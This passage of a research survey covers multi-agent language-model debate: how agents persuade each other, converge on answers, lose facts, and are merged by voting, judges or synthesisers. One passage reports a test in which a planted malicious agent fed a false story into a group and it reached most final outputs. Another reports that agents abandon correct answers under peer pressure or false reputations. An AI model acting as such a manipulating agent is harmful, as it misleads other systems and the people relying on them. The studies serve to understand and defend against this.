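Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, reports an apparently opposite result. Committees of two or three newer models discussed 50 survey questions on political and social issues, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Some committees used only GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, some used three OpenAI models, and some combined Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, a Thinking Machines model. At each turn, the speaker was instructed to be friendly and look for common ground, instructed to be hostile and test every position, or given neither instruction. It then wrote a reply, said how far it agreed with the message it was answering, and gave its current choice.

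The tone of the instructions changed how much agreement the agents reported, but the agents rarely changed their choices. Under friendly instructions, they reported strong agreement with the incoming message in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies, depending on the committee, compared with 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile instructions. A separate model that read the replies without the agents' own ratings mostly rated them the same way, so the tone also affected how agreeable the writing was. In every type of committee, an agent's last choice matched its first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

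Agents often conceded openly when they changed their answers. In one exchange, Terra answered that homosexuality is "not a moral issue". Inkling replied that in a survey this could look like evading the question of whether same-sex relationships are acceptable. Terra had not considered how people read the survey. It found the argument persuasive and switched to "morally acceptable".

#### Why the two studies differ

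Much of the contrast comes from which questions the studies count. The figure of 94% to 99% unanimity in Batra and colleagues' debates covers only questions on which the agents initially disagreed. Qian counted every question, including those on which the agents already agreed and had nothing to concede. In the GPT-4o experiment with full reasoning, agents changed 50.6% of their answers to disputed questions. Those questions made up only about a fifth of the total, so if the agents had kept their answers to the rest, about 89% of all answers would have stayed the same, which is close to Qian's figures. That assumption is reasonable, since Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, found almost no changes when two models started out in agreement.

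Initial agreement cannot fully explain why so few agents changed their choice, because few did so even when Qian prompted disagreement. In a further test on the mixed committees, Qian privately instructed one agent to argue against the message it was answering. The share of recipients who leaned towards disagreement rose from 25.7% in the original debates to 76.0%, but the share who changed their choice rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%. The recipients could still see the challenger's first answer, and where it matched their own, they may have had less reason to take the sudden opposition seriously.

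Agents can converge strongly even when they have no correct answer to check against. Batra and colleagues break down their results by type of question for Qwen3.5-9B. Compared with reflection, debate raised unanimity by 37 points on moral trade-offs and 34 points on public policy, where the benchmark has no correct answers, and by 20 points on academic problems with known answers. Qian suggests that agents converge more readily on questions with a checkable answer, because they can test a flawed argument against it. That would imply that agents hold firm on matters of opinion, which these results do not support. The results also depend on how divided the agents were at the start, so they do not show that opinions are easier to change than facts.

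The choice of models is a better candidate explanation. Batra and colleagues used models with roughly eight to ten billion parameters, while Qian and colleagues used newer models, most of them much more capable. But newer models don't always change their answers less often. On the MMLU-Pro questions that each model's own agents disagreed on, Hao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers in self-reflection and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%, with the older GPT-4o in between. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer answers after seeing its peers' positions (47.8%) than after reconsidering alone.

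The prompt may also explain part of the firmness. Qian's instructions tell each agent that its position may stay the same and that it should not change its position merely because it has to report one. The word "reconsider" had a large effect on GPT-4o, so a sentence like that could easily have a larger one. A fair test would give Qian's models questions on which they disagree, with and without that sentence, and add a reflection control. None of these studies did this. On the present evidence, the choice of questions accounts for most of the contrast, and models and prompts probably account for the rest.

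Even when models kept their choices, discussion sometimes weakened their agreement with their own earlier statements. Qian had the two models with readable probabilities rate those statements, once after a peer's argument and once after meaningless filler of the same length. After a peer disagreed, Qwen3.8-27B's rating dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, while Inkling's stayed at the top of the scale in 44 of 52. A loop that records only final choices would miss these partial concessions.

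### Who persuades whom

If models differ in how easily they yield, the outcome of a mixed loop depends on which model revises and which one it reads. Laustsen and colleagues measured this tendency to yield in seven open models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters. Two models labelled the same text, for instance as sarcastic or literal, and explained their choice. When they disagreed, one model read the other's label and explanation, then decided again. The researchers ran each step ten times and measured how much the probability of the peer's label rose. If a model calls a text sarcastic in all ten runs on its own, but literal in eight of ten after reading a peer that chose literal, the influence score is 0.8.

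Most scores were above 0.5, so disagreeing peers usually had a large effect. The receiving model mattered more than the persuading one, with average scores varying about twice as much between receivers (standard deviation 0.19) as between persuaders (0.10). Gemma 27B was the most easily persuaded, with average scores of 0.78 to 0.89 on the three tasks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b averaged only 0.28 on sarcasm, although it was a strong persuader.

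Neither consistency nor size was a reliable sign that a model would win a disagreement. When it worked alone, Gemma 27B gave nearly every text the same label all ten times, but it then abandoned those labels more readily than any other model. Across models and tasks, more consistent models were on average more easily persuaded (a rank correlation of 0.61). In mixed pairs from the Gemma and Llama families, small models persuaded large ones at least as well as large ones persuaded small ones, though small Qwen models had little success with large ones. One small dissenting agent can therefore overturn a much larger model's judgment, which is a security risk in systems where outsiders can contribute agents.

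Sometimes a model became more confident in its own label after reading an objection. This happened in about 15% of interactions on sarcasm, 12% on common-sense questions and 7% on sentiment. Qwen 72B reacted this way most strongly. Such a model may be moving away from its peer's answer whether or not the objection is sound, and a designer might mistake this for careful judgment.

Small changes to the prompt affected which agent's answer prevailed. When Qwen 72B disagreed with Llama 70B about sarcasm, Qwen's influence score was 0.13. Removing Qwen's own earlier answer from its prompt raised the score to 0.76. Keeping the answers but removing all the explanations raised it to 0.53. The same changes had little effect on Llama 70B. Designers who shorten prompts to reduce how much agents read could therefore unintentionally make some agents much more easily swayed.

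#### Arguments, labels and reputations

Laustsen and colleagues tested whether models are persuaded by an argument or by its source. They presented each model's own label and explanation as its peer's, and the peer's as its own. Both Llama 70B and gpt-oss-20b gave more weight to the text that gpt-oss-20b had written, whichever model it was attributed to. For this pair, the argument's content mattered more than its source, although a persuasive argument may still be wrong.

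Attribution still affects which answer an agent chooses. Batra and colleagues found that labelling a peer's response as the agent's own multiplied the odds that the agent chose its answer by between 2 and 4, even though the text was the same. Moving that text elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect. They also described the peer as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record. In all three models, the record mattered more than the title, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. Giving more weight to the record is sensible, but the models had no way to check it. In a loop, a false reputation stated in the prompt would shift the verdict just as a real one would, which is another reason to keep answers anonymous.

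Whether this persuasion helps depends on the task. The exchange improved performance most on sarcasm, the hardest of the three tasks, and generally worsened it on sentiment, which the models could mostly judge alone. False objections to a nearly finished draft pose a similar problem, since a model that is usually right has more correct answers for a persuasive peer to overturn. Laustsen and colleagues tested compressed versions of open models in a single exchange with two possible answers, so their scores may not hold for longer discussions or the strongest commercial models.

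### Prompts that push agents to agree

Designers often tell agents that they are colleagues, reviewers or rivals. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such descriptions by adding statements about how the agents relate to one another and changing nothing else in the debate. The statements described attitude (how favourably one agent regards another), trust (how far it believes the other's statements) or influence (how it responds to the other's opinions and proposals). Each could be positive, negative or explicitly neutral, and a fourth version had no such statements. Three different models answered alone, then revised their answers twice after reading one another's.

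The effect was largest in a team of open models answering 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, with statements about influence:

| Questions with initial disagreement | All relations negative | All relations positive |
|---|---|---|
| Ended in consensus | 33.8% | 76.9% |
| Ended in wrong consensus | 11.2% | 32.0% |
| Share of consensuses that were correct | 66.9% | 58.4% |

Positive relations roughly doubled the number of correct consensuses and nearly tripled the number of wrong ones, so any given consensus was less likely to be correct. Correct two-to-one majorities turned into wrong consensus less than 3% of the time under either prompt. Nearly all the extra wrong agreement therefore came from groups that began with a wrong majority or with three different answers, much as in the debates that Batra and colleagues ran.

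This pattern did not hold for a team of three GPT models, where positive relations increased consensus over negative ones in only one of six comparisons on questions with known answers. The advantage of leaving relations unstated was more consistent. Across both teams, two benchmarks and three kinds of statement, fully positive relations gave lower accuracy than no statement in 10 of 12 comparisons. Explicitly neutral relations lowered both accuracy and consensus in all 12. For accuracy, it is therefore better to leave out such descriptions, even neutral ones, unless a test on the actual task shows that they help.

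These prompts changed the agents' conclusions, while Qian's tone instructions mostly changed their manner. One possible reason is that an agent can be friendly just by replying politely, whereas a statement about influence is an instruction about how to treat another agent's proposals. The models and questions also differ, which could explain the result too.

Requiring agreement can also reduce accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), panels of language-model judges had to reach a consensus, and their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. When panels deliberated without having to agree, accuracy hardly changed (51.1% before and 50.0% after). A loop that must end in agreement may therefore do worse than one that can end in a split decision.

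The opposite remedy is to tell agents to resist their peers. Hao and colleagues tried this on the 20% of their GPT-4o cases in which an agent seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer. The prompt reduced harmful switches by 1.4 points and helpful ones by 2.1 points, and accuracy did not measurably improve. When the researchers used the answer key to select agents that were right but at high risk of switching to a wrong answer, a similar prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points.

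In practice, a loop has no answer key to show which agents are right. Given one agent that later switched answers and one that didn't, a statistical model using only first-round information rated the switcher as more likely to switch about 80% of the time. For harmful switches the figure was only 66%, and guessing would give 50% in both cases. Encouraging independence helps if the loop can identify which agents to protect, which requires evidence from outside the discussion, such as a calculation it can run or a source it can open.

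## Merging answers, and what merging loses

After the agents finish revising, the loop has to turn their answers into a single result. It can count votes, have the agents negotiate until enough of them accept one answer, ask a judge to pick the best answer, or have a synthesiser write a new one. Voting and judging return an answer that some agent gave, so they discard good points in the losing answers. Negotiation and synthesis can keep those points, but the resulting text may hide that the agents disagreed.

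### Voting and negotiated consensus

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven decision rules while keeping the rest of the debate the same. Under the three consensus rules, agents work on an answer until a majority, a larger majority or all of them accept it. Under the four voting rules, they discuss the question and then vote on the candidate answers. Depending on the rule, each agent picks one answer, approves as many as it likes, ranks them, or divides a fixed number of points among them.

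Voting did 13.2% better than consensus on reasoning tasks, while consensus did 2.8% better on knowledge tasks. This may be because agents discussing a fact can correct one another's errors, whereas faulty reasoning tends to produce different wrong answers, so the wrong votes are divided among them.

The reasoning figure probably overstates how well voting works. The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and one of the largest gaps was on MuSR, a benchmark of long puzzles such as murder mysteries. That gap arose because the small model failed to follow the prompt, and it disappeared with the 70-billion-parameter version. A designer using a current model should expect a smaller difference and test both rules on the actual task.

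Kaesberg's (2024) master's thesis, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, uses the same framework and adds a judge that alone chooses the answer. Like voting, the judge did better on logic-based tasks than on knowledge tasks. Results improved with more agents and when every agent drafted its own answer first, but worsened with longer discussions. Changing what the agents could see when they voted made little difference. Kaesberg also had a single agent challenge the final answer. This agent could detect wrong answers but not directly improve them.

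Kaesberg cites earlier experiments in which the order of the options influenced how models voted, so a program should shuffle the options for each voter. But a reader who sees a 3–2 tally knows that two agents disagreed. A negotiated consensus leaves only a text that enough agents accepted, so the reader can't tell whether they found it convincing or just gave way.

### Picking the best answer

Selection needs no agreement among the agents, only a good judge. Kaushal and Singh (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, had five small models answer 270 questions on facts, reasoning and specialist subjects, then compared four ways of choosing among the five drafts:

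- Direct selection: GPT-4o reads all five drafts and picks one.
- Blind ranking: GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, ranks the drafts without knowing which model wrote them.
- Rubric: an agent scores each draft on several criteria, and the highest total wins.
- Debate: each draft gets a defender, the defenders exchange statements and rebuttals, and GPT-4o picks the winner.

GPT-4o then compared the chosen drafts and said which it preferred.

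| Method | Reported win rate | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Direct selection | 82.5% | 6,400 |
| Debate | 13.8% | 15,884 |
| Blind ranking | 3.2% | 6,323 |
| Rubric | 0.6% | 8,346 |

Kaushal and Singh conclude that deliberation costs more and gives worse answers, but their experiment is too circular to show that the answers are worse. GPT-4o both picked the direct-selection answer and judged the final comparison, so the comparison largely measured GPT-4o's agreement with itself. The ranking is consistent with this. Direct selection came first, and second was debate, the only one of the other three methods in which GPT-4o is named as making the choice.

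A second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with GPT-4o on 68.4% of comparisons and on 78.1% of those that direct selection had won, but it had also written one of the five drafts. The win rates add up to 100%, so they look like shares of the questions rather than results of separate contests against direct selection. The paper reports preferences but not how often each method chose a correct draft, even though every question had a researched reference answer.

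The paper's explanation for the result also fits poorly. It suggests that deliberation loses information when agents synthesise several outputs, but all three protocols return one of the original drafts rather than a synthesis. The study does give designers a useful baseline, since any elaborate procedure should have to beat a capable judge that simply reads all the answers. A fair comparison would score the choices against the reference answers, or use a judge that had neither written nor selected any of the answers.

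### A synthesiser's instructions

A synthesiser has more freedom than a judge because it can combine drafts. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MAVEN*, publish the prompts for a question-answering system that does this. Several agents first give quick answers, and a planner turns these into a plan. Three drafts follow from the plan: a general one, a sceptical one and one centred on numbers. The synthesiser receives the plan and the drafts, with instructions to:

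1. Find the core information that all the drafts contain and agree on.
2. Find contradictions and differences in viewpoint.
3. Find valuable information that appears in only one draft.
4. Write a "consensus draft" containing the shared information and the valuable unique information. Where drafts contradict each other, either state the contradiction objectively or choose the side with stronger evidence.

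The third instruction keeps material that a vote would discard, but the fourth allows the synthesiser to leave out a conflict. Suppose a town is considering electric buses. According to both the general and numerical drafts, the buses will pay for themselves in eight years. According to the sceptical draft, battery replacements could wipe out the savings. The instructions allow the synthesiser either to report this dispute or to decide that the evidence favours eight years and write only that. The two drafts that agree aren't independent evidence, because they follow the same plan and may come from the same model.

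If the synthesiser leaves the objection out, the rest of the system is unlikely to recover it, because the printed prompts for the later steps contain the merged draft but not the three original ones. In those steps, a Skeptic questions the merged draft, a Responder defends it, and a Researcher checks claims using only the model's memory. A Judge then accepts the draft, revises it or orders a new plan. The Skeptic might still raise battery replacements, but it would have to come up with the objection independently.

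The synthesiser has to identify the contradictions before it can deal with them, but the prompt calls for only the finished draft. Having it list the contradictions too would take little extra work. An auditor could then check the final text to see whether the synthesiser reported each one, resolved it with a reason or dropped it.

Yao and colleagues tested the system on four sets of 300 questions. It was 0.7 to 4.3 points more accurate than the same model working alone, and its explanations scored 4.8 to 10.0 points higher on an automated measure of plausibility and causal depth. Removing the step that writes drafts from several perspectives lowered accuracy by 1.0 point on one benchmark and 1.7 on another, or three and five questions out of 300. These differences are too small to show that merging several drafts makes answers more accurate. The evidence for better explanations is stronger,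 but readers still can't tell from a fuller explanation which conflicts the synthesiser left out.

### Drafting for groups of people

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system for helping groups of people find common ground. Participants in small groups in the United Kingdom each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each participant would rank them. A simulated election based on those predictions selected the leading statements. Participants then criticised the winning statement, and the system used their critiques to write new versions.

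Participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The revised statements also incorporated minority criticism while respecting the majority's position. The people whose views the system merges read the result and can say if it misrepresents them, which is a safeguard that most agent loops lack. An agent can do the same only if the designer gives it another turn after the synthesis, and its approval means less if it tends to agree with whatever it reads. The Habermas Machine is also designed to produce statements that people will endorse, and it doesn't check whether the factual claims in those statements are true.

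The later paper *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested such summaries on a larger scale. It collected opinions from 3,000 people on ten questions, then had another 4,500 people rate summaries of those opinions on how representative, informative and neutral they were, and say whether they would approve them for policy use. When language models judged the summaries, they agreed only weakly with the human ratings, so the researchers trained a smaller model on those ratings and used it to evaluate 18 language models. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. If a designer asks another language model whether a synthesis is fair, its answer may therefore differ from that of the people whose views were summarised.

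### Tracking facts through a discussion

Agents can lose information as they rewrite their answers in response to one another, before the synthesiser starts work. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *The Deliberative Illusion* with a method called DelibTrace. They used 710 ethics cases from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,044 news stories likely to divide opinion. For each case or story, GPT-5 broke the background into atomic facts, short statements that each make one checkable claim, and marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone interprets or answers the question. The average news story had 15.8 facts, 8.2 of them critical.

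GPT-5 also divided the facts into four overlapping sets, none of them complete. Each agent received one set and an assigned answer, yes or no, and wrote an opening statement that was supposed to mention all its facts. The agents then revised their statements over three rounds, in one of three communication patterns:

- Fully connected: every agent reads every other agent's statement.
- Tree: each agent exchanges statements only with the agents directly above and below it.
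- Chain: the agents form a line, and each exchanges statements only with its neighbours.

After each round, GPT-5 checked which of the original facts still appeared.

#### The retention formula

The researchers compared two sets of facts with the Jaccard index:

retention = (number of facts in both sets) / (number of facts in either set)

For the whole system, the first set contains every fact the agents received, and the second contains every fact that at least one agent still mentions. The second set can contain only facts from the first, so the index is the share of received facts that at least one agent still mentions.

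The same formula is harder to interpret for a single agent. In one ethics case, a woman has repeatedly reminded her boyfriend to renew his passport before a trip abroad, and wonders whether it would be wrong to stop. One agent started with six facts and argued that she was wrong. After three rounds, it mentioned two of those facts and one it had learned from other agents. Its retention was 2/7, or 28.6%. If it had learned nothing, it would have scored 2/6, or 33.3%, so learning that fact lowered its score. Its last statement no longer mentioned the passport, and it now thought her choice "isn't wrong".

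This flaw makes the results for individual agents look worse than they are. News agents started with 5.1 facts on average, so an agent that ended by stating all 15.8 would score only about 32%. The flaw doesn't affect the system-level results.

#### How much the groups kept

The opening statements together contained nearly all the critical facts. After three rounds, these shares remained:

| Model and topic | Fully connected | Tree | Chain |
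|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, ethics | 46.5% | 35.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4.1, news | 32.2% | 27.6% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, ethics | 76.7% | 77.4% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, news | 64.8% | 61.9% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, ethics | 78.3% | 77.2% | 78.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, news | 71.5% | 70.2% | 70.9% |

The choice of model mattered much more than which agents read each other's output. Only GPT-4.1 clearly benefited when every agent read all the others. The headline figure, that discussion erases up to 72% of critical facts, comes from GPT-4.1 on news. The other two models lost between 22% and 38%.

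Rewriting alone explains only part of the loss. On news, GPT-4.1 agents lost 19.2 points of critical-fact retention in a three-round reflection control and 67.8 points in the fully connected discussion.

The prompts probably contributed to the difference. Wan and colleagues told agents to keep their known facts and details as far as possible, but also to write a single paragraph. An agent that responds to several others in one paragraph has less room for its own evidence. From the first round of discussion, the prompt contained the agent's previous statement and its peers' statements but not the original facts, so agents could not look up a fact once they had all stopped mentioning it. A loop that supplied the sources in every round might lose much less, but the study did not test one.

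#### Which facts count as critical

Three human annotators checked GPT-5's critical-fact labels by choosing which fact in each pair was critical for discussing the issue. Their choices matched the labels 76.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and agreement among the annotators was 0.541. Because people often disagreed about which facts mattered, a small difference in critical-fact retention shouldn't be given much weight. The match with GPT-5 and the agreement among annotators were both much higher on whether statements reflected the agents' assigned facts (90.0% and 0.789) and assigned positions (98.0% and 0.947).

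GPT-5's matching rules were also strict. A fact counted as lost if a statement supported only part of it. An agent that replaced "expired since May 2018" with "expired for a long time" might lose the fact even if the exact date didn't matter to the question.

This is part of a broader objection to treating every missing fact as damage, since leaving things out is partly what a summary is for. Wan and colleagues accept that some compression is necessary and call for a way to distinguish it from harmful loss. Some of GPT-4.1's poor result may come from a tendency to write briefly. When they asked each model to describe 100 news articles briefly, GPT-4.1 used 86.6 words on average, Qwen 133.3 and Gemini 145.7.

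To check whether the missing facts mattered, the researchers had GPT-5 judge whether the surviving facts would seriously mislead a reader about the original case. Even when they pooled the facts that any agent still mentioned, GPT-5 judged the result seriously misleading in 64.5% of ethics cases and 58.4% of news cases after three rounds, up from 31.0% and 33.9% after one. Retained facts were also slightly more abstract than lost ones, averaging 2.73 against 2.33 on a five-point scale. These are a model's judgements, but they are consistent with the worry that a summary keeps general claims and drops their conditions.

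A test on final answers is less informative. It used only ethics cases with a clear human verdict that a single model had judged correctly from the full background. After discussion, the group's majority was wrong in 19.2% of them. Discussion could not improve on the single model, which was right in every case by selection. Each agent in a group also started with less evidence than the single model and with an assigned position, so lost facts may not be the main cause of the errors.

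#### Keeping the argument without the evidence

Telling agents to be stubborn kept them divided for longer but barely changed how many facts survived. Wan and colleagues measured division by the entropy of the agents' positions:

H = −(p log p + q log q)

Here p is the share answering yes and q the share answering no. The value is highest when the group is evenly split and zero when it is unanimous. It fell from round to round in ordinary discussions and stayed much higher with stubborn agents. A group can therefore still be split at the end even though both sides have stopped mentioning the facts behind their positions, and recording who disagreed would then preserve very little.

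Mixing models helped less than a comparison with OpenAI models alone suggests. On news, a group combining GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen kept 59.8% of critical facts, compared with 35.7% for a group of three OpenAI models. But separate fully connected groups for each of the three models averaged 56.2%, so most of the improvement may come from replacing OpenAI models with models that drop fewer facts.

The loss also makes a group easier to mislead. In another test, one agent in a GPT-4.1 group received a false version of the news story and argued for the opposite answer. The false information appeared in 58.9% of final outputs, although GPT-4.1 identified every false version when it could read the full article. Critical-fact retention was 19.3%, down from 32.2% without the malicious agent. The paper suggests a drop about twice as large because it compares the 19.3% with 46.5%, which is the ethics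 figure.

Wan and colleagues propose keeping shared evidence ledgers and tracking caveats explicitly. A ledger would list each fact and its source separately from the paragraphs that agents keep rewriting. The synthesiser could still write a short answer, and an auditor could use the ledger to check what the answer left out. The ledger would also help agents recover a correct minority answer, a harder task that is possible only if the minority's evidence is still available.

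### Fewer ideas and stronger biases

Creative work may have no correct answer to converge on, and a user may want several different answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) ran each method 15 times per prompt and measured how much the results differed. The prompts asked for scientific ideas, argumentative essays, unusual solutions to practical problems and general creative writing. In the standard debate, five copies of a model revised their answers twice, and the same model then picked one as the final result.

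Debate improved quality in all eight combinations of two models and four benchmarks. For scientific ideas, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 66.5 to 74.0 and Gemma 3 12B's from 75.3 to 82.5. Diversity of meaning fell in all eight combinations, but usually by very little. On a scale from 1 (all 15 results are identical) to 15 (all are completely distinct), the largest fall was from 2.69 to 2.44. Single answers from these models were already very similar, so debate caused only a small part of the sameness.

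Without further assumptions, less diversity among agents in one session doesn't imply less diversity between sessions, although Nguyen and colleagues argue that it must. If all five agents adopted the first idea of one agent chosen at random, they would end each session in complete agreement, yet the results would vary between sessions as much as single answers do.

Their remedies worked better than the theory. They gave each agent a fixed way of thinking, such as analytical, emotional or analogical, and let it read only the two answers least like its own. The diversity of scientific ideas rose to 3.04 with Qwen and 3.51 with Gemma, well above the single-answer level. Quality stayed close to standard debate in most tests, although Qwen's score for scientific ideas fell from 74.0 to 71.5. A designer who wants a range of ideas could also keep several answers instead of selecting one.

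Convergence does more harm when the agents share a bias. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) had ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano build investment portfolios, and groups of six GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 agents judge pairs of answers written by those two models. At low sampling temperatures, which make a model's output less random, modest initial biases became a biased consensus within one or two rounds. The investors concentrated on American shares, and the judges favoured answers from their own model. Portfolio returns and agreement with human judges were also worse at low temperatures.

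Okawa explains this with a model from physics in which each agent chooses between two options:

m(t + 1) = tanh[(J × m(t) + h) / T]

Here m(t) is the group's average position in round t, from −1 if everyone chooses option B to +1 if everyone chooses option A. J is the strength of conformity, h is each agent's own bias towards A, and T is the randomness. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. In a large group, even a tiny bias can produce strong agreement once J exceeds T. In groups of three to ten agents, the shift to strong agreement is more gradual.

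Suppose J = 1 and h = 0.05. At T = 0.5, an agent that ignores its peers chooses A about 55% of the time, but a large group that starts evenly split ends with about 98% choosing A. At T = 2, the lone agent chooses A about 51% of the time and the group only about 52%. A synthesiser that received the group's answers at T = 0.5 would find almost no disagreement to report, even though the agents' own preferences were weak.

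DelibTrace is a rougher test of the same idea. Its agents began with partial evidence and assigned positions, yet the final majority matched the model's direct answer in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, topic and communication pattern. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that groups drift towards the model's prior preference. But the model read the full background before giving its direct answer, so some groups may have matched it by reaching the conclusion that the evidence supported.

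Raising the temperature is a crude remedy because it adds randomness to good judgements as well as biased ones. Okawa found that mixed groups of agents also resisted biased consensus. That protection depends on the agents having different biases, so a designer should first ask each model the question separately. If they all favour American shares on their own, mixing them is unlikely to help.

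## Mathematical models of whether discussion approaches the truth

Okawa's formula predicts how strongly a group will agree but has no term for the right answer. Whether agreement brings a group closer to the truth depends on what each agent can learn from the others. Economists worked out the ideal case long before language models existed.

### Ideal reasoners

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considered two people with a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had seen the same evidence. They see different evidence, and each updates by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives. Aumann proved that if their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on without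 end.

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) describes a conversation in which two people take turns announcing their probabilities and updating on what they hear. If each could have observed only finitely many things, they agree after finitely many announcements.

Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 9, and Ann and Ben want the probability that it is 3 or 4. Ann learns only whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben learns only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8 or equal to 9. The number is 1. Ann announces 1/3, and Ben then announces 1/2. If Ann's range were 4–6, she would have known from Ben's 1/2 that the number was 4, and she would have announced 1. She repeats 1/3 instead, so Ben infers that the number is in 1–3 and changes his answer to 1/3.

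Such conversations can be short. Aaronson (2005) proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two people can, with high probability, bring their estimates within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. He also showed that reasoners with limited computing power can imitate the conversation, although his procedure takes time exponential in a power of 1/ε.

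Even ideal reasoners can agree without using all their evidence. If Ann sees one fair coin toss and Ben sees another, both will announce a probability of 1/2 that the tosses match, and neither will have a reason to change that estimate. Their observations together determine the answer, but they will find it only if they say what they saw. InfoDelphi's forecasters had a similar problem when they exchanged probabilities without reasons.

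Language-model agents break most of the assumptions of Aumann's theorem, so the theorem lends no support to any agreement they reach. Copies of one model may share something like a prior, but different models do not. Agents usually state an answer without a probability, and the explanation they write may not be the reason they changed their answers. They also don't update by Bayes' rule. GPT-4o, for example, often changed its answer when Hao and colleagues merely asked again.

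### Counting peers' answers

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models agents that count their peers' answers. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer (the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution) and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, including itself.

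Let a be the weight on the right answer and S the total weight, so that the agent's belief in the right answer is p = a/S. If N identical agents all read one another, an average of Np of them answer correctly. The expected new belief is:

(a + Np) / (S + N) = (pS + Np) / (S + N) = p

Belief can rise or fall in any one debate, but on average it stays where it started. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

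Take three agents with weight 2 on the right answer and 1 on the wrong one. Each is right with probability 2/3, and the first round can go four ways:

| Agents that answer correctly | Probability | Belief after reading | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/27 | 2/6 | wrong |
| 1 | 6/27 | 3/6 | wrong |
| 2 | 12/27 | 4/6 | right |
| 3 | 8/27 | 5/6 | right |

The average of the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 2/3. A majority vote on the same answers is right with probability 20/27, or about 0.74. If the agents update first and then vote on fresh answers, the vote is right with probability 0.72, so in this example the discussion makes the vote slightly less accurate.

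Voting helps here because the right answer is more likely than the wrong one. If the weights were reversed, a single agent would be right a third of the time and the vote only 26% of the time. Choi and colleagues' guarantee for voting therefore assumes that the right answer has the largest weight.

Belief stays flat because the agents give a peer's wrong answer as much weight as a right one. When the agents are identical, a peer's answer is a random draw from a belief the reader already holds, so an ideal reasoner who knew this would ignore it. Choi and colleagues show that the group's average belief also stays flat when agents have different beliefs, provided they all read one another and have equal total weights.

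The model describes the average better than it describes herding. In the three-agent example, the chance that all agents agree starts at 33% and never exceeds about 46%, but the long debates that Batra and colleagues ran nearly always ended in unanimity. Agents that each copied a random peer would also keep the average flat, and would end up unanimous. A flat average in an experiment is therefore weak evidence that agents follow this counting rule.

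### The seven-benchmark comparison

Choi and colleagues then compared debate with voting, using five copies of a small model. The benchmarks covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense and choosing the better of two chatbot responses. Every debate ended in a vote, and the figures are average accuracies:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
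| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| All agents read one another, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| All agents read one another, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Agents read only some peers, two rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| A central agent combines answers, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

The vote's advantage is less general than the averages suggest. With Qwen, the vote beat the two-round debate in the third row only on arithmetic (99% against 76%) and school mathematics (94% against 89%). It tied on sentence completion and lost by small margins on the other four benchmarks. On formal logic, for example, the difference was two questions out of 126. With Llama, the vote won on five benchmarks and lost on two.

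The evidence that belief stays flat is also mixed. Choi and colleagues plot the agents' average accuracy over five rounds and describe the curves as essentially flat. Most are, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The curves also appear to begin after the first exchange. A single Qwen agent averaged 81.4% on arithmetic, but the first plotted value is 54.0%, so the largest change may have come before the plot starts.

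The method of extracting answers also affected whether debate or voting scored higher. On school mathematics with Qwen, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% with the answer-extraction program from Du and colleagues' work. When Choi and colleagues told agents to write their final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. Some earlier reports that debate beats voting may therefore reflect how a program parsed the answers.

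These are 2025 results, mostly on models far weaker than those of late 2026. The differences were smaller in the checks on larger models. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on school mathematics and the two-round debate scored 94.0%. With three GPT-4 agents, the two methods differed by at most about 1.5 points on four benchmarks.

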